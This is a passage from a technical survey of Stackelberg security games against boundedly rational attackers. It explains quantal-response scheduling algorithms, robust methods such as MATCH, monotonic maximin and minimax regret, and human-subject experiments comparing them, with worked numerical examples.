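Mai and Sinha's faster method starts with GOSAQ's change of variables and then adds a penalty for each unit of guard time. Once the penalty is fixed, the targets no longer share a limited supply of guards, so the program can work out the best coverage of each open site separately. Mai and Sinha show that an exact formula gives this coverage, so the method doesn't need PASAQ's segments. The organiser should choose the sites first and then adjust the penalty, but the method is fast only if it sets the penalty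 before choosing the sites. Reversing the order is valid when just one set of sites is best at the final penalty. This condition occasionally fails, so Mai and Sinha combine the fast method with the MILP to keep a guarantee. The combination solved problems with up to 5,000 possible sites within 90 seconds.

Retailers face nearly the same mathematical problem in pricing. *Constrained Pricing in Choice-based Revenue Management* (2025) sets prices for customers who choose among products by the quantal response formula, with price in the role of coverage. The paper also solves a sequence of MILPs that approximate curves with straight segments. In its tests, this worked better than running the binary search with the approximation tool built into Gurobi, a commercial solver.

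Planning is harder against several quantal attackers with different payoffs, because the defender maximises a weighted sum of ratios, one for each attacker. Putting the ratios over a common denominator would multiply the attackers' exponentials together, so the terms would no longer separate by target. *Algorithms for a risk-averse Stackelberg game with multiple adversaries* (2023) addresses this problem for a defender who also dislikes risk. Its better method approximates the problem with mixed-integer convex programs. After two hours, its schedules were within 2 per cent of the optimum on average, but the method is much slower than PASAQ is with one attacker.

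Heuristics remain an option when the problem has no structure that an exact method can use. Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023), in *Duel-based neuroevolutionary method for Stackelberg Security Games with boundedly rational Attacker*, train a neural network to compare two schedules and use its comparisons to guide an evolutionary search. The network only has to rank the schedules correctly, without estimating their payoffs.

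Random choice can also be added purely to make a problem easier to solve. In Sinha's model of risk-averse players, the follower does not choose by quantal response, but his response can change too abruptly for a solver to use its slope. Sinha adds a small reward for spreading choice over several actions, which smooths the response. The method's error bound assumes that the solver finds the global optimum. In tests with a one-hour limit, the method matched an exact mathematical program on small and medium security games, and neither was consistently better on the largest.

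### General games

Game theorists call the leader's best commitment against a quantal follower a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. It needs no rule for breaking ties. Rahman and colleagues point out that a quantal follower has exactly one response to each commitment and that this response changes continuously with the commitment, so a best commitment always exists.

Černý, Lisý and colleagues, in *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium*, studied the problem for any game in which the leader commits to a mixture of actions and the follower then chooses once. They show that in a zero-sum game the leader earns at least as much against a quantal follower as at a Nash equilibrium, because she gains from every mistake he makes. In other games she may earn less, because his mistakes can hurt both of them.

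Černý and colleagues also conjecture that the number of false peaks can grow with the size of the game. For any n, they construct a zero-sum game where the leader has two actions and the follower has n responses. If she plays her first action with probability p, he loses 10ⁱ · p by choosing response i, for i from 2 to n. When p is far below 10⁻ⁱ, this loss is negligible, so she gains little from it. When p is far above 10⁻ⁱ, he almost never chooses that response. Near p = 10⁻ⁱ, he chooses it fairly often and loses a noticeable amount, which produces a small peak in her payoff. Her payoff therefore has n − 1 peaks, which they confirmed numerically for games with up to 100 responses.

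This is a serious warning about local search, but the example is extreme. With 100 responses, the largest payoff is 10¹⁰⁰, so the example is little help in judging how many peaks a game with payoffs between −10 and 10 is likely to have.

The binary search carries over unchanged to general games. Černý and colleagues trace it to a method for optimising ratios that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. (Anyone who implements their printed algorithm should correct two slips. The next guess is half the *sum* of the bounds, not half their difference, and the search should lower the upper bound, not raise the lower one, when a guess fails.)

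The test is harder in a general game than in a security game, where the coverage of a target affects only attacks on that target. In a general game, each of the leader's actions can affect the follower's payoff from every response, so each exponential contains all of the leader's probabilities. Černý and colleagues first tried to approximate these functions directly, but the program could not handle more than five leader actions.

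The method works much better in games where the leader's payoff from each response is a fixed multiple of the follower's, including all zero-sum games, where the multiple is −1. The program can then treat the follower's expected payoff from a response as one variable and approximate two curves in it, as PASAQ does with coverage. Černý and colleagues also prove a better error bound for these games, in which the error falls with the square of K, the number of segments. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight segment is at most proportional to the square of the segment's width, so doubling the number of segments cuts the bound to a quarter.

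Other games need two variables per response, one for how strongly it attracts the follower and one for what it gives the leader, and the program must multiply them. A standard relaxation, McCormick's envelope, replaces each product with four linear inequalities that enclose it. This keeps the program small but introduces an error that does not shrink to zero as the number of segments grows.

*Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2020) tested its algorithm on games with 3,000 to 7,500 leader actions and 50 responses. Where payoffs were fixed multiples of each other, the algorithm was up to 25.5 times faster than a single start of a local search. With exponential response curves, as in quantal response, 20 random starts of the local search never came within 1 per cent of the algorithm's solution. A few starts usually sufficed with response curves that flatten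 out, such as logarithms, so the difficulty for local search comes from the exponential curve.

For other general games, solving the relaxation was up to 3,030 times faster than one start of the local search, but the solutions were often worse, by up to 12 per cent with exponential curves. A leader with time to spare might therefore do better with local search.

For very small games, a simpler approach is to carry out each test in the binary search by trying a grid of strategies, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) does. *Responding to Promises* (2024) shows that, with quantal followers, a small change in the leader's strategy can change the follower's response, and hence the leader's payoff, only by a limited amount. A fine enough grid therefore contains a strategy whose payoff is close to the best possible. The number of grid points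 grows exponentially with the number of leader actions, so this approach is limited to games with few of them.

### Games with several moves

A follower who moves more than once may choose imprecisely at every decision. Černý, Lisý and colleagues model him this way in *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*. They argue that people tend to decide as they go rather than pick a complete plan at the start. Making a quantal choice at each decision differs from making one quantal choice among complete plans, so the leader cannot list the follower's plans and use the methods for one-shot games.

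One of their examples shows how much λ can matter. The follower can stop at once, which gives the leader 18 and him 14, or continue. If he continues, the leader chooses between a safe move, which gives her 12 and him 16, and a threat. After the threat he chooses once more, and his better option gives her −8 and him 11. The threat makes continuing less attractive to him, but she suffers if he continues anyway.

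With λ = 0.83, he continues only about 8 per cent of the time when she plays the threat, and she earns about 16.0, compared with 13.0 from the safe move. With λ = 0.33, he continues 27 per cent of the time despite the threat, and she earns about 11.0, compared with 14.0 from the safe move. A perfectly rational follower stops if she plays the threat more than 40 per cent of the time, but a commitment close to that limit earns her much less against either quantal follower.

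Černý and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information. They adapt an earlier proof for rational followers, which encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as a game. The earlier proof assumed that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. A quantal follower splits ties evenly, so they had to change the payoffs and show that a threshold on the leader's payoff still separates solvable 3-SAT problems from unsolvable ones.

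Their algorithm writes the leader's payoff as a ratio whose numerator and denominator are sums over the follower's complete plans, then applies the binary search. Each test is a MILP that replaces exponentials with line segments and handles products by writing one factor digit by digit. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of the follower's decision points, so the method suits games where the leader plans many moves but the follower makes few choices, such as one where an intruder picks a destination while patrols move around a network.

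In tests on four patrol games, the MILP solved the largest in about three and a half hours, while COBYLA, a general-purpose solver, finished none of them within three days. With four moves in one of the games, the MILP's schedules were better by 16 to 18 per cent of the defender's payoff range for the two lower values of λ. But COBYLA sometimes did better in small games, and was ahead by 21 per cent with two moves and λ = 1 in the same game. The MILP's coarse approximation probably explains some of that gap, because it used only three segments and a sharper response needs more.

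### Attackers who choose a route

In network interdiction, an adversary such as a smuggler or hacker crosses a network, passing several points that the defender could guard. Most work on this problem assumes a perfectly rational adversary. *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) instead models an adversary who chooses each next step with quantal-response probabilities. Under certain conditions, these steps are equivalent to a single quantal choice among complete paths, where a path's payoff is the sum of the payoffs at its nodes.

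The formula for one choice then has a term for every path. If a route passes 20 crossings with two options at each, there are more than a million paths. Mai and colleagues use dynamic programming to avoid listing them, working backwards from the destination. The combined weight of all onward paths from a node depends only on the nodes directly after it, so the computation can handle the 40 nodes one at a time. They compute the slope of the defender's payoff in a similar way, which lets a local search run quickly on large networks.

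Local search is still not guaranteed to find the best schedule here. However, if the adversary can visit only one guarded point of his choice, the problem becomes convex and local search finds its global optimum. Mai and colleagues prove that this schedule is also close to optimal for the full problem when two quantities that depend on the network and the payoffs are small.

The paper's introduction describes the problem with a boundedly rational adversary as NP-hard, but the theorem proves hardness only in the perfectly rational limit, so it is less clear whether the full problem is hard for a quantal adversary. The proof also uses an adversary payoff that is nonlinear in coverage, whereas the payoff in a standard security game is linear. The theorem therefore does not directly settle the hardness of interdiction with ordinary security payoffs, even for a rational adversary.

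## Defences that do not rely on one fitted model

A schedule tuned to one value of λ can fail badly when that value is wrong. If the defender in the two-target game plans for λ = 2 and the true value is 0.25, she plays x = 0.67 and earns −0.35, where MAXIMIN would give her −0.14. In the 2012 paper that introduced MATCH, Pita and colleagues refitted λ separately in 15 games with eight targets and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. They had picked games in which the schedule for λ = 0.75 did poorly, and each estimate came from about 40 people or fewer, so the true range is probably narrower. The model itself may also be wrong. In 83 of 100 games, a chi-squared test rejected the distribution of attacks that quantal response predicted. In the 15 refitted games, it also rejected the predictions made with the new values of λ.

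In robust optimisation, the defender specifies a set of choices the attacker might make and plans for the worst of them, rather than relying on one model. COBRA's margin defines one such set, and MAXIMIN uses the largest, which allows any choice. The methods below assume less than perfect choice but more than MAXIMIN does.

### MATCH: a limit on what each mistake can cost

MATCH still assumes that the attacker will probably choose his best target, but it limits the damage if he doesn't. The defender picks a number β, and no deviation may cost her more than β times what it costs him:

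```
maximise     γ
subject to   Σₜ xₜ = m,   0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1
             Σₜ qₜ = 1,   qₜ ∈ {0, 1}
             0 ≤ v − Uᵃ(t) ≤ (1 − qₜ) M       for every target t
             γ ≤ Uᵈ(t) + (1 − qₜ) M           for every target t
             γ − Uᵈ(t) ≤ β (v − Uᵃ(t))        for every target t with xₜ < 1
```

The first four lines of constraints find the attacker's best target as DOBSS does and cap γ at the defender's payoff there. In the last line, v − Uᵃ(t) is what the attacker gives up by choosing t, and γ − Uᵈ(t) is what the defender loses if the attacker does so. Fully guarded targets are exempt because their coverage cannot be increased. Without that exemption, the program would split into one linear program per target, as the program for the SSE does.

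In the two-target game, the attacker's sacrifice at A is 20x − 12 and the defender's loss is 11 − 14x. Setting the loss equal to β times the sacrifice gives x = (11 + 12β)/(14 + 20β).

| β | Coverage on A | Defender's value γ | Her payoff if he attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAXIMIN) | 0.786 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.17 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.676 | 0.29 | −1.24 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.41 | −1.52 |
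| ∞ (SSE) | 0.600 | 0.60 | −2.00 |

MATCH has no cutoff like COBRA's, because its last constraint applies however much the attacker gives up. In the earlier variant where an unopposed attack on A costs the defender 80, COBRA with ε = 2 left her with −22.6 if he attacked A. MATCH with β = 1 raises the coverage of A from 0.7 to 0.90, and the same attack then gives her −6.5. If an attacker who chooses at random gives up s points on average, the constraint guarantees the defender an expected payoff of at least γ − βs.

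That guarantee weakens as the attacker gets more careless, which is the main objection Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues raise in *Monotonic Maximin*. Pita and colleagues use β = 1 throughout and see an advantage in not having to refit β for each game, as they would λ. But β depends on the payoff scale, as ε and λ do. Doubling all the attacker's payoffs lowers the MATCH coverage from 0.676 to 0.648, exactly as doubling β would.

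### Monotonic maximin: better targets are at least as likely

Jiang and colleagues drop the parameter altogether. They assume only that the attacker is at least as likely to choose a better target as a worse one:

```
Q(x) = all attack probabilities y with yᵢ ≥ yⱼ whenever Uᵃ(i) ≥ Uᵃ(j)
defender's problem:  choose x to maximise the smallest Σᵢ yᵢ Uᵈ(i) over y in Q(x)
```

Targets with equal expected payoffs must be attacked with equal probability. Quantal response satisfies the condition at every λ. So does a population of attackers with different values of λ, even though a single fitted λ can misrepresent that population. SUQR does not always satisfy it. In the two-target game, when coverage on A is between 0.55 and 0.6, the SUQR attacker is more likely to attack B although A has the higher expected payoff. Loss aversion, distorted probabilities and a preference for unguarded targets can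 break the condition in the same way.

For any schedule, the worst attacker in Q(x) picks with equal probability among his K best targets, for some K. The defender therefore needs to check at most one average for each K.

In the two-target game with x above 0.6, the defender must consider an attacker who always chooses B, which gives her 3 − 4x, and one who flips a coin, which gives her 3x − 2.5. These payoffs are equal at x = 11/14, so monotonic maximin returns the MAXIMIN schedule and the same value, −0.14. The schedules match because each unit of coverage moved from B to A raises her payoff by 10 at A and lowers it by only 4 at B. Against the coin-flipper, she therefore keeps adding coverage to A until both targets give her the same payoff and his choice no longer matters. No other guarantee covering every λ could do better, since −0.14 was already the most she could earn against λ near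 0.25.

A third target can separate the two methods. Add a target C where the attacker gets 1 if unguarded and −9 if guarded, and the defender gets −6 and −4. The attacker hardly wants C, and a guard there hardly helps. With one guard for all three targets, the schedules are:

| Schedule | A | B | C | Worst case, any attacker | Worst case, monotonic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXIMIN | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | −4.67 | −3.44 |
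| Monotonic maximin | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −5.50 | −2.33 |

MAXIMIN assigns the guard to C two-thirds of the time because an attacker might always choose C. No monotonic attacker would do that while B is better for him. Under the monotonic maximin schedule, he expects 4 from B and −1.5 from both A and C, and the defender's worst case is an even three-way split. Moving more coverage to A would raise her average against that split, but C would then be worth more to the attacker than A, and an attacker who split his choice between B and C would leave her with about −3.25.

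### The program, and a faster variant

The set Q(x) depends on the schedule, but only through the attacker's ranking of the targets. For a fixed ranking, finding the worst y is a linear program. Linear programming duality turns that minimisation into a maximisation with the same value, which can then merge with the defender's own. Eight targets have 40,320 strict rankings, so Jiang and colleagues let 0/1 variables choose one, with zᵢⱼ = 1 if target i ranks at least as high as j:

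```
maximise     t
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ = m,   0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1
             Uᵃ(i) + M (1 − zᵢⱼ) ≥ Uᵃ(j)                 for every pair i, j
             t ≤ Uᵈ(i) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ                 for every target i
             0 ≤ wᵢⱼ ≤ N zᵢⱼ,   zᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}
             zᵢⱼ + zⱼᵢ ≥ 1,   zᵢⱼ + zⱼₖ − zᵢₖ ≤ 1
```

N is another large constant, and the last line forces the z variables to describe a consistent ranking. We can read wᵢⱼ as a transfer of payoff from target i to target j. A good payoff at i can make up for a poor one at j only if i ranks at least as high as j, which means the attacker chooses i at least as often. In the three-target game, the defender's payoffs are −0.5 at A, −1 at B and −5.5 at C. Transferring 1.83 from A to C and 1.33 from B to C brings all three to −2.33.

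The program needs a 0/1 variable for every ordered pair of targets and took 446 seconds with ten targets. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer top-monotonic maximin, which assumes only that the attacker is at least as likely to attack his best target as any other. It solves one linear program per target, so it runs in polynomial time. It took 0.19 seconds with ten targets and 1.8 seconds with 70. Intermediate versions rank the best two or three targets.

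However, their argument that the linear programs can ignore ties for the best target does not hold in every game. In the three-target game, the programs find a guarantee of −2.70, but the definition gives −2.58 at the SSE schedule, where all three targets tie and a top-monotonic attacker must split evenly between them. The −2.70 guarantee is safer to rely on because it does not depend on the tie being exact.

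Monotonic maximin depends on ties in a similar way. In the three-target game, A and C tie under its schedule. If the attacker values C very slightly more than the defender thinks, her guarantee drops from −2.33 to −3.25. She can protect herself by moving 0.01 of coverage from A to C, which lowers the guarantee only to −2.36, but the program does not make this adjustment.

In simulated games with six targets, three guards and uncorrelated payoffs, monotonic maximin guaranteed the defender 0.37 on average against the worst monotonic attacker. The best quantal schedule guaranteed 0.10 and MATCH 0.01. Monotonic maximin maximizes this guarantee by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap shrank when Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the attacker's payoffs, and larger errors eliminated monotonic maximin's lead.

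### Intervals for payoffs and coverage

Small errors do more damage when the defender must plan for the worst combination of them. Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, put several kinds of error into one program. Each attacker payoff lies within an interval, guards may carry out the schedule imperfectly, and the attacker may misread it. Together these give a lowest and a highest payoff that he might see at each target, which limits what he can do:

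```
perfect attacker:     never chooses j if some target i has lowest Uᵃ(i) > highest Uᵃ(j)
monotonic attacker:   yᵢ ≥ yⱼ whenever lowest Uᵃ(i) ≥ highest Uᵃ(j)
```

Suppose that in the two-target game the attacker chooses perfectly and the defender knows each of his payoffs to within 0.5. She can rule out an attack on A by setting x to 0.65, which guarantees her a payoff of 0.4. This is the same schedule as a margin of 1 gives. If the actual coverage can also be off by up to 0.01, and the attacker's reading of it by a further 0.04, she needs x = 0.70 and her guaranteed payoff falls to 0.16. If the attacker is only monotonic, she raises x to 0.79 and can guarantee only −0.20.

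The MILP has the same structure as the one for monotonic maximin. A 0/1 variable indicates whether each condition holds, and duality merges the attacker's worst choice into the defender's maximisation. In six-target games with payoffs uncertain by 0.1 and both coverage errors at 0.01, the combined program guaranteed 0.19 on average. Plain monotonic maximin fell to −0.97, below methods that handled only payoff or coverage errors. The combined program took 85 seconds for nine targets with wider intervals. The problem is much easier with a perfect attacker, because a binary search can find each target's required coverage separately. That version took 0.05 seconds for 320 targets.

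### Intervals around a behavioural model

A defender with some data on past attacks may not want to throw the fitted model away. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, keep it but put an interval around the weight of each target, which in quantal response is exp(λUᵃ(t)). If Lₜ and Hₜ are the lowest and highest weights at the given coverage, the worst case for a fixed schedule solves

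```
minimise     Σₜ yₜ Uᵈ(t)
subject to   Σₜ yₜ = 1,   Lₜ z ≤ yₜ ≤ Hₜ z      for every target t
```

where yₜ is the probability of an attack on t and z stands for one divided by the sum of the weights. This is a linear program in y and z. The method takes its dual, runs a binary search on the defender's value, and replaces the remaining curves with K straight segments, so each test is a MILP as in PASAQ. The schedule's shortfall from the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to the search tolerance plus 1/K.

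Suppose the defender in the two-target game has fitted λ = 0.76 but allows each weight to be up to 1.5 times larger or smaller. The odds of an attack on A could then be 2.25 times what the model predicts. The schedule tuned to the fitted model, x = 0.715, might earn as little as −0.14, no more than MAXIMIN. At x = 0.75 she is sure of at least −0.09, and if the fitted model is exactly right she earns −0.04 instead of −0.01, a small loss. She still has to choose the width of the intervals, and the paper gives no rule for this and reports no experiments.

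### Regret

A defender who plans for the worst case may give up a lot to guard against a loss she can hardly reduce. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) instead minimise her regret, the gap between how well she does and the best she could have done had she known the attacker's payoffs.

In one example, the defender gets −7 from an unopposed attack on target 1 and −6 if she stops it. A guard improves her payoff by 11 at target 2 and by 8 at target 3. The attacker's payoffs are known only to lie within wide intervals. MAXIMIN keeps the only guard permanently at target 1, where he raises her payoff by only 1, and its largest regret is 11. The minimax-regret schedule covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and its largest regret is 6.2.

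In the running two-target game, suppose each attacker payoff could be off by up to 2. The coverage at which he switches from A to B could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Maximising the defender's lowest possible payoff gives x = 0.786, but if he would have switched at 0.4, she gives up 1.54. Minimax regret gives x = 0.7, which keeps her within 1.2 of the best she could have done, but lowers her worst possible payoff from −0.14 to −1. It therefore suits a defender who will be judged against what was achievable, but not one who must avoid very bad outcomes.

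The regret constraint must hold for infinitely many combinations of payoffs. The program therefore starts from a short list of scenarios s, each with a known best value Vₛ, and solves

```
minimise     R
subject to   R ≥ Vₛ − Uᵈ(t) − (1 − qₛₜ) M      for every scenario s and target t
             the DOBSS best-response constraint on qₛₜ in each scenario
             Σₜ xₜ ≤ m,   0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1
```

A second procedure searches for the scenario in which the resulting schedule has the most regret and adds it to the list, and the program runs again. A faster binary search can replace the MILP. The method took about ten minutes for 50 targets. The search for the worst scenario is approximate, so it may miss one with greater regret, though in tests it came within 1 per cent of slower solvers. The defender can also use regret to decide which payoffs to ask an expert about, since narrowing an interval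 is only useful if it would change the schedule.

In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues extend the idea to an attacker who follows SUQR and to uncertainty about both players' payoffs. They developed this extension for wildlife parks, where rangers may have counted animals in only part of the area. They still take the weights of SUQR as known, so the guarantee covers errors in the payoffs but not in the model of the attacker.

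### Risk measures as a guarantee against wrong probabilities

A defender may also be wrong about outside conditions such as the weather or where animals will be. The convex risk measures in Sinha's 2026 model, which earlier described a cautious poacher, apply to the defender too, and they amount to a form of robust planning. If condition k has estimated probability pₖ and gives a payoff Xₖ, then

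```
−(1/r) log Σₖ pₖ exp(−r Xₖ)  =  the smallest value, over all probabilities q,
                                of Σₖ qₖ Xₖ + (1/r) Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)
```

A player who uses the measure on the left plans as if an opponent could change the probabilities of the conditions, but faced a penalty that grew as he moved them further from the estimate. In the earlier example with r = 2, a hunting ground with a payoff only in wet weather was worth 0.28 to the poacher. In the worst case used to calculate that figure, dry weather is 88 per cent likely, which lowers the expected payoff to 0.12, and the penalty in the second term adds 0.16. A larger r reduces the penalty for any given change and so protects against larger errors in the estimate.

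This protects the defender only against errors about the conditions, because the model still assumes that she knows the attacker's risk measure and that he responds to it exactly. For some popular risk measures, such as an average with an extra penalty for results below it, Sinha constructs games in which no small change to the schedule can produce the response the defender hopes for.

The exact program uses big-M constraints for the attacker's best response, but it still contains exponentials and products of unknowns, so it is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, not a MILP. Sinha tested the schedules on 1,592 location records from elephants with GPS collars in Lobéké National Park, planning with the earliest 70 per cent and evaluating on the rest. Schedules that allowed for risk did essentially no worse than a risk-neutral schedule. They did clearly better mainly when each patrol could visit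 only one place and the simulated attackers were strongly risk-averse.

### Attackers who teach the defender a false model

Any defender who learns from past attacks gives the attacker a reason to choose attacks that mislead her. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues study this in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, where the attacker can choose perfectly but imitates quantal response with a false λ. The defender learns that λ and plays her best schedule against it. In their two-target example, the attacker picks targets at random to look irrational, which raises his payoff from 1 to 4.5 and lowers hers from 10 to −9.5.

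In the running two-target game, a perfect attacker who behaves honestly faces x = 0.6 and gets 0. If he imitates an attacker with λ ≈ 0.6, the defender raises x to about 0.73. He then earns about 0.82, even though he must sometimes attack A to keep up the pretence, and she earns −0.06 instead of 0.6. He gains because she leaves B more exposed when she guards against mistaken attacks on A. The paper proves that he cannot gain from this pretence in zero-sum games.

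The defender can counter this imitation by committing, before any learning, to a schedule for each value of λ she might learn. The attacker knows this commitment when he chooses which value to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues divide the values of λ into intervals and assign one schedule to each. Under a fixed schedule, the attacker's payoff never falls as λ rises, so he imitates the top value of whichever interval he picks.

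To steer him towards a particular value λₗ, the defender responds to every other value with the schedule that gives him the least. Let r* be the most he could then get elsewhere. For λₗ itself, she needs the schedule that is best for her among those giving him at least r*. A binary search guesses her value v₀ and tests it with

```
maximise     δ
subject to   δ ≤ Σₜ exp(λₗ Uᵃ(t)) (Uᵈ(t) − v₀)
             δ ≤ Σₜ exp(λₗ Uᵃ(t)) (Uᵃ(t) − r*)
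             Σₜ xₜ ≤ m,   0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1
```

The guess is achievable if the maximum is zero or more. Approximating the curves with straight segments turns this test into a MILP, as in PASAQ. The defender repeats this for every λₗ and keeps the best result. In simulated games with up to 100 targets, she recovered much of what she had lost to deception, and attackers chose values of λ close to the upper limit of 10. The largest games took about 25 minutes to solve.

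In the running game, the defender's best plan is to answer every learned λ below the top interval with x = 0.6, which gives the attacker 0 however he behaves. If she learns that λ is about 10, she plays x ≈ 0.62. The attacker then does best to act rationally, and she earns nearly 0.5. But she cannot distinguish an attacker who fakes mistakes from one who really makes them. If his λ is truly 0.76, the threat of x = 0.6 does not change his behavior, and she has to carry it out. She then earns −0.70, whereas trusting the fitted model would earn her −0.01. A MATCH schedule with β fixed in advance avoids this dilemma because past attacks do not affect it.

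### What the guarantees cost

Against different attackers in the two-target game, the schedules perform as follows:

| Schedule | Coverage on A | Perfect attacker | Quantal, λ = 0.76 | Coin flip | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.600 | 0.60 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −2.00 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.676 | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.47 | −1.24 |
| Minimax regret, payoffs within 2 | 0.700 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
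| Tuned to λ = 0.76 | 0.715 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Monotonic maximin, MAXIMIN | 0.786 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The SSE figure for a perfect attacker assumes that he breaks ties in the defender's favour. MATCH gives up about half of that payoff but loses far less to a quantal attacker. Complete protection lowers the defender's payoff against a perfect attacker by 0.74, but the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker to use it.

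Whether the defender should use MAXIMIN depends on the same threshold as in the comparison with the SSE. Compared with any coverage from 0.6 up to 0.786, MAXIMIN is better only if the attacker chooses A more than 2 times in 7. Choosing A is a mistake that loses him 1.5 points at x = 0.676 and 2 points at x = 0.7.

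## Which model protects best against real people

How much a defender should give up for protection depends on how often people make mistakes that hurt her, which only experiments can show. The 2013 study by Yang and colleagues is the broadest comparison, testing ten schedules from seven methods on the same players in the same games.

### Seven games, ten schedules

Players chose one of eight gates, which shared three guards, as in the earlier treasure game, but the screen always showed the exact chance of meeting a guard.

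Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables and sorted them into four clusters by features such as the ratio of the attacker's rewards to his penalties. They discarded the tables for which different methods gave similar schedules, which left about 250, and used the table nearest the centre of each cluster as games 1 to 4 below. Because of the discarding, the choice of method probably matters more in these four games than in a typical game. Games 5 to 7 are the three games from the earlier student experiment that were not zero-sum. All three fell into the same cluster, so that experiment had covered only a narrow range of games.

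The players were Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 100 tasks with an approval rate above 95 per cent. The 80 workers who supplied the data for fitting the models did not take part in the main round. In that round, each new worker played four of the seven games against all ten schedules and got no feedback until the end. Workers earned 50 cents plus one cent per point, and the average bonus was $1.45. They took 28 minutes on average to make 40 choices, or about 42 seconds per choice.

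Yang and colleagues show the defender's average payoffs only as charts, but their appendices list every schedule and how often people chose each gate. The averages work out as follows, with the fitted parameters for the two prospect-theory methods, BRPT and RPT:

| Game | BRQR, λ = 0.76 | COBRA | RPT | MAXIMIN | BRPT | DOBSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.55 | −1.05 | −1.59 |
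| 2 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.80 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.29 | −1.18 | −1.01 | −0.67 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −1.13 | −1.43 | −1.21 | −1.82 | −2.06 |
| 5 | −0.62 | −0.79 | −0.87 | −1.31 | −1.67 | −1.32 |
| 6 | −0.68 | −1.11 | −1.03 | −1.36 | −1.08 | −0.97 |
| 7 | −1.04 | −1.25 | −1.58 | −1.77 | −1.65 | −1.85 |
| Average | −0.13 | −0.64 | −0.67 | −1.08 | −1.21 | −1.23 |

BRQR, the schedule tuned to quantal response, came first or tied for first in all seven games. Its lead was statistically significant over MAXIMIN in every game, over DOBSS in all but game 6, and over COBRA in five games, though in game 4 only at the 10 per cent level. Only 60 people played game 6, compared with 82 to 92 for the others. BRQR with λ = 0.55 and the schedule based on QRRU did about as well.

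DOBSS and BRPT each plan for a single predicted target, and on average both did worse than MAXIMIN, which makes no prediction. Adding a margin to prospect theory, as RPT does, raised the average score by about half a point per game. So a defender who plans for a single predicted choice seems to gain little from replacing expected payoff with a psychologically richer measure.

The fitting round used the same seven payoff tables as the main round, which could have led to overfitting. The λ of 0.76, however, came from the student data, so games 1 to 4 were new to it. With this λ, the average lead over COBRA was 0.68 in those four games and 0.27 in the three old ones. Overfitting can't easily explain the larger lead, though the way Yang and colleagues picked the new games partly does.

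### The gate nobody should want

Outside game 2, COBRA did worst relative to BRQR in game 4, mostly because of gate 5. The attacker's reward there is 2 and his penalty is −9, which puts the gate outside COBRA's margin, so COBRA covers it only 4 per cent of the time. But 15 per cent of players chose it. Each of those choices left the defender with an expected payoff of −9.2, and together they lowered her average by 1.4 points. The gate lowered her average even more under DOBSS, where 22 per cent of players chose it.

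This is the hard cutoff that critics of COBRA had warned about. BRQR assumes that every gate has some chance of being attacked, and it covers this gate 20 per cent of the time. That was still too little, since 13 per cent of players chose it. QRRU, which models people as drawn to the least-guarded gate, raised the coverage to 34 per cent. Only one player in 92 then chose gate 5, and the defender averaged 0.20 instead of −0.13.

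Yang and colleagues compared QRRU with plain quantal response in a second round of four new games, in which the two produced very different schedules. In two of the games, the plain quantal response schedule left a gate nearly unguarded even though a successful attack there would hurt the defender badly. QRRU scored about 0.8 and 0.7 points higher than BRQR with λ = 0.76 in these games, and both differences were significant. In the other two games, an attack on the least-guarded gate lost the defender only 1 point, and the methods' scores did not differ significantly.

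QRRU's advantage therefore depends on the payoffs. These four games were among the 10 out of 1,000 in which the schedules differed most, so gains this large should be rare.

### The same schedules with different people

Game 5 was structure one in the student experiment, and both studies used the same DOBSS and COBRA schedules, so comparing the results gives a rare check on whether they carry over from one group to another. Against students who could read the probabilities, DOBSS scored −2.19 and COBRA scored −0.33. Against the Mechanical Turk workers, DOBSS scored −1.32 and COBRA scored −0.79. COBRA did better both times, but its lead shrank from nearly 1.9 points to about 0.5.

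The order changed in game 7, which the students had played as structure three. DOBSS did significantly better than every other schedule against the students, but against the workers it earned −1.85 and finished last of the six methods in the table.

Yang and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted choices. Quantal response was no better than perfect rationality at predicting the most popular gate, because both always rank the gate with the highest expected payoff first. But it better predicted how choices would spread over the other gates. This matters to the defender because an attack on a rarely chosen gate can still cause her a large loss.

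### MATCH overtakes quantal response

A year before the full 2013 study appeared, Pita and colleagues tested BRQR against MATCH, which uses no fitted model of the attacker. In their trial, 363 people played a total of 8,823 times across 104 games, far more games than any earlier trial had used. Yang and colleagues had recommended four of the games. Pita and colleagues selected the other 100 from 1,000 random games in which the two sides' payoffs ranged from unrelated to almost exactly opposed. The selection included games where the two methods nearly agreed and games where they differed sharply.

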